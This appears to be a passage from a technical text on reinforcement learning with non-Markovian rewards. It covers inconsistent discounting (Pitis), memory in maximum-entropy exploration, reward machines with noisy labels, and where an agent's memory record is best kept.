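### An agent that keeps postponing work

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent with two objectives, work and play. At every step it does one or the other. Playing earns 0.5 towards the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Working earns 0.3 towards the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two returns:

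| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the environment has only one state, so an agent that doesn't remember playing faces the same table tomorrow and makes the same plan. It plays forever and gets 1.00, the lowest total in the table. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which always plans to collect its reward at the next step, fails the same way.

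Most of this loss comes from making a new plan every day. An agent that had to choose one memoryless policy in advance could choose "always work" and lose only 0.20. Randomising wouldn't help it, because playing with probability $q$ at every step gives a total of $3-2q$.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose each objective satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and is dynamically consistent, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions agree with tomorrow's. The combined preference should have both properties too. It should also satisfy Pareto indifference, which means that it ranks two options equally whenever every objective does. The method of combining should work for any set of objectives and give each of them some influence. By Pitis's impossibility theorem, no combined preference that ignores the past can meet all these conditions if there are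 three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

The core of the proof starts with a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, apart from a constant, with the same weights in every state. Suppose two ways of continuing after the next step are equally good for objective 2 but differ by $\Delta$ for objective 1. Before the step, objective 1 discounts this difference by $\gamma_1$, so the combined values differ by $w_1\gamma_1\Delta$. Dynamic consistency gives the combined value a Bellman equation with its own discount factor $\gamma$, so the difference must also be $\gamma w_1\Delta$. Therefore $\gamma = \gamma_1$. Swapping the objectives gives $\gamma = \gamma_2$, so the combination works only if the two discount factors are equal.

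To escape, Pitis lets the weights depend on the past. After every step, the agent updates the weight of each objective $i$:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}.$$

This takes one extra number per objective. The theory leaves the choice of $\gamma$ open. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play falls to 0.56 after the first step. A second day of play is then worth $0.56 \times 0.5 = 0.28$, less than the 0.3 for working, so the agent works from the second day on. The discount factors here are constant, so the weights depend only on the step number and the agent needs only a clock to track them. If the factors varied with the state and action, the agent would have to update the weights at each step from its actual history.

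There is an argument for some forgetting. An agent that sticks perfectly to its first plan lets its preferences on the first day decide everything it will ever do, even if its preferences change. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent averages the updated weight with the objective's current original weight, giving the updated one a share $\eta$. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value play only as an occasional break:

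| $\eta$ | Resulting behaviour | Value by the first step's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

At $\eta = 0.9$, the plan loses only 3% by the standards of the first day, and the later preferences still get their breaks.

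### Tossing a coin instead of remembering

A robot that explores a building once, with no reward to guide it, should spread its visits evenly. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, measure evenness by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of the run that the agent spends in state $s$. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal.

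In their example, the agent starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to explore both. Suppose each room has 16 squares, and ignore the space between them. A run that covers both rooms has an entropy of 5 bits, and a run that covers the same room twice has 4. An agent that remembers where it has been always gets 5. An agent with neither memory nor a clock must go left with the same probability $p$ every time it is in the middle. It covers both rooms with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half, as in the fruit task, so its average entropy is at most 4.5 bits.

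Averaged over many runs, a coin-tossing agent still spends equal time in both rooms. The entropy of its average visits is the full 5 bits, and earlier theory on exploration used this entropy as its criterion. The criterion is a utility of expected totals, with visits in place of rewards, so memory adds nothing by that measure.

With a clock, the agent could solve this example by going left at the start and right halfway through. But if moves sometimes fail, a clock is no longer enough, because the agent can't tell from the time which squares it has covered.

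Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory always achieves the best expected entropy, whatever has happened so far. A memoryless policy, even one with a clock, does strictly worse after any prefix that ends in a state where the best memoryless policies all have to randomise. Let $p$ now be the probability that such a policy picks the right action there. Let $H^*$ be the best entropy the agent can still get, $H_2$ the next best and $H_{\min}$ the worst. Then

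$$(1-p)(H^*-H_2) \;\le\; \text{expected loss} \;\le\; (1-p)(H^*-H_{\min}).$$

Once the coin-tossing agent has explored one room, $p$ is one half and the only possible results are 5 and 4 bits, so both bounds give a loss of half a bit.

They also computed the best policies for two small tasks. In a three-state version of the two rooms, with nine steps, the policy with memory produced the best possible run every time. The memoryless policy chose at random in the middle and often ended up with a less even run. In the second task, one state was hard to reach. Both policies reached it equally well, but only the policy with memory then balanced its visits to the others.

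Finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard in general. The merging test helps in small cases. Nine steps through three states allow up to 19,683 sequences but only 55 different sets of visit counts. With 100 states and 100 steps, however, there are more than $10^{58}$ sets of counts. Mutti and colleagues suggest smaller records, such as a short window or a fading count of visits to each state. A window of two states is enough in the three-state task because it shows which side the agent has just come from. In the other task, any window shorter than the whole run loses relevant information.

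### When the rewards stop

An agent can keep a clock or a list of visited places by itself, but to track its total reward, it must find out what each new reward is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy trained on a Markov reward reads only the current state, so the designer can switch off the reward signal after training. An agent with a target total, or with a nonlinear utility over several totals, still needs the signal or a good estimate of it, even after it stops learning.

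In the earlier example with a target of 4, where the last choice is between a sure 1 and a gamble, an agent with a correct record succeeds 70% of the time. If the signal disappears at deployment and the recorded total stays at 0, training has given the agent no reason to prefer either option, because neither can reach 4 from 0. If it happens to gamble, it succeeds 40% of the time, whereas an agent designed without a record could take the sure 1 and succeed 50% of the time.

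Rewards in training often come from a simulator or from people's ratings, which may not be available after training. The designer can train a model to estimate the rewards, but its errors add up in the record. If the model overestimates every reward by 0.05, the recorded total is 3 too high after 60 steps, so an agent that has earned 1 has a recorded total of 4 and acts as if it had reached its target. Independent errors that average zero do less harm. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, the total is typically off by about 0.4 after 60 steps.

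Some tasks avoid the problem because the environment keeps a record of the relevant quantity. A home battery controller that needs the day's peak demand can read it from the electricity meter, both during training and afterwards.

### One wrong label

After training, an agent with a reward machine no longer needs rewards, but it still needs labels to know which memory state it is in. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, so it estimates the chance that each square contains gold. For one square with pyrite, the estimate is 60%. If the robot treats anything above 50% as gold, digging there moves its machine to "has gold". The robot then stops looking and takes the pyrite to the depot. Each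 memory state is computed from the one before, so a single mistake can carry over to every later step.

Whether the mistake lasts depends on the machine. Suppose the coffee robot owes one cup for every ring of the bell and counts the rings. If it hears a ring that never happened, it delivers one unwanted cup and its count is right again. If it misses a ring, it stops with one cup still owed. Later rings raise the true and recorded counts equally, so the robot stays one cup behind for the rest of the run. In the simpler task, where several rings call for only one cup, the next ring corrects the error.

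To allow for such errors, the agent can keep a belief $b$, a probability for each memory state, as with *RM-VLM*. After each step it computes

$$b'(u') = \sum_{u,\sigma:\;\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'} b(u)\,P(\sigma),$$

where $P(\sigma)$ is the probability that $\sigma$ is the true set of labels. The sum covers every combination of old memory state and labels that leads to $u'$.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The grid has 108 squares, two of them with coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. If the agent visited every square once, the sensor would correctly detect coffee 1.98 times on average and falsely detect it 1.06 times. Only 65% of detections are therefore correct, so after one detection the agent believes with probability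 0.65 that it has coffee, and its policy can take that doubt into account.

The update itself is also flawed, as Li and colleagues point out, because it treats every label as independent evidence. If the coffee agent bumps into a wall and stays on the same square for two more steps, with the same reading each time, its belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. In the mine, digging three times in the doubtful square would raise the belief in gold from 60% to 94%. Li and colleagues warn that such overconfidence can be dangerous. They propose training a model to predict the memory state from the whole history, but this requires the true labels. Parac and colleagues do not correct the flaw and report that it made little difference in their experiments.

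They also infer the machine from noisy labels. They draw ten definite sequences of labels from each run, according to the probabilities. A logic solver then looks for a machine that balances simplicity against the number of sequences it explains, so the machine doesn't need extra memory states to account for every sensor error. The method assumes the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded.

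The main tests used three tasks in the office grid and three in a continuous world of moving coloured balls. In each task, the sensor for the first event was noisy, and its readings were right 90% or 80% of the time. The agent usually did about as well as one that had the correct machine from the start, although it took longer to learn. It did worse when it had to visit four places in order with 80% reliability, because one difficult set of maps lowered the average. A method that assumed perfect labels did well in the office without noise and much worse with it. A recurrent network that received the same labels never solved an office task consistently, even without noise, though it slowly learned some of the ball tasks.

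With all readings 80% reliable, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, somewhat worse with four and very badly with five. The chance of a successful run with no label errors falls exponentially with the length of the task, so the solver had too few clean examples of the longer tasks to work from.

The method of committing to labels above a threshold was sensitive to the choice of threshold. When readings were 80% reliable, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every event, so the agent couldn't learn a machine.

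In a test on the coffee task with all three relevant sensors noisy, the agent did better with the machine it had inferred than with the correct one. The noise moved a little probability to "task finished" at every step, so runs could end too early. This probability built up more slowly with the inferred machine.

### Where to keep the record

A designer can keep the record in the policy (for instance, in the state of a recurrent network), in a separate tracker such as a reward machine, or in the environment. For the coffee robot, the record in the environment could be an order slip that stays on the counter until someone delivers the coffee.

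| Place | How the agent can lose the record | How the record can become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Training never teaches the network to keep it, or a restart clears it | The network overwrites or distorts it |
| Separate tracker | The labels or rewards stop arriving, or a restart clears it | Labels are mistaken, or the machine doesn't match the goal |
| Environment | Someone removes it | Someone alters it, or the agent misreads it |

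A policy that keeps its own record doesn't need labels or a designer who knows what matters. In principle, this kind of record is enough. Li and colleagues prove that acting with uncertain labels is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state combines the environment state and the memory state, and a recurrent network can be trained on any POMDP. But the network has to learn from rewards what to store, and the recurrent agent in the office never did. Errors in the record are also hard to find, because no single number in the network's state represents "coffee owed".

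A tracker is given the structure of the task, and a person can read and correct its state, but it is vulnerable to bad input. How much bad input harms performance depends on what else the policy can see. In the design of Li and colleagues, the policy receives the full history of observations as well as the tracker's belief. They prove that the quality of the labels then doesn't affect the best achievable return, because the policy could in principle ignore the tracker. In the mine, where the robot knows its position, it could learn from training rewards that one square never yields a reward. The policy of Parac and colleagues sees only the current observation and the belief, so it can't check an earlier label.

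An order slip survives a restart, and the robot can see it, so the reward is Markov again without any internal memory. A slip written by the customer also protects against a missed bell, but one the robot writes after hearing the bell preserves any mistake the robot made. Anyone who can reach the counter can tamper with the slip, including the robot, which could throw it away without delivering anything.

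A tracker can recover from some errors if it also stores the raw observations. If someone later finds that a sensor was faulty between steps 200 and 300, the tracker can recompute its belief from step 200 with corrected probabilities. A tracker that kept only its current memory state could not do this. However, the log of observations grows with every step, even when the goal itself requires only one bit of memory.
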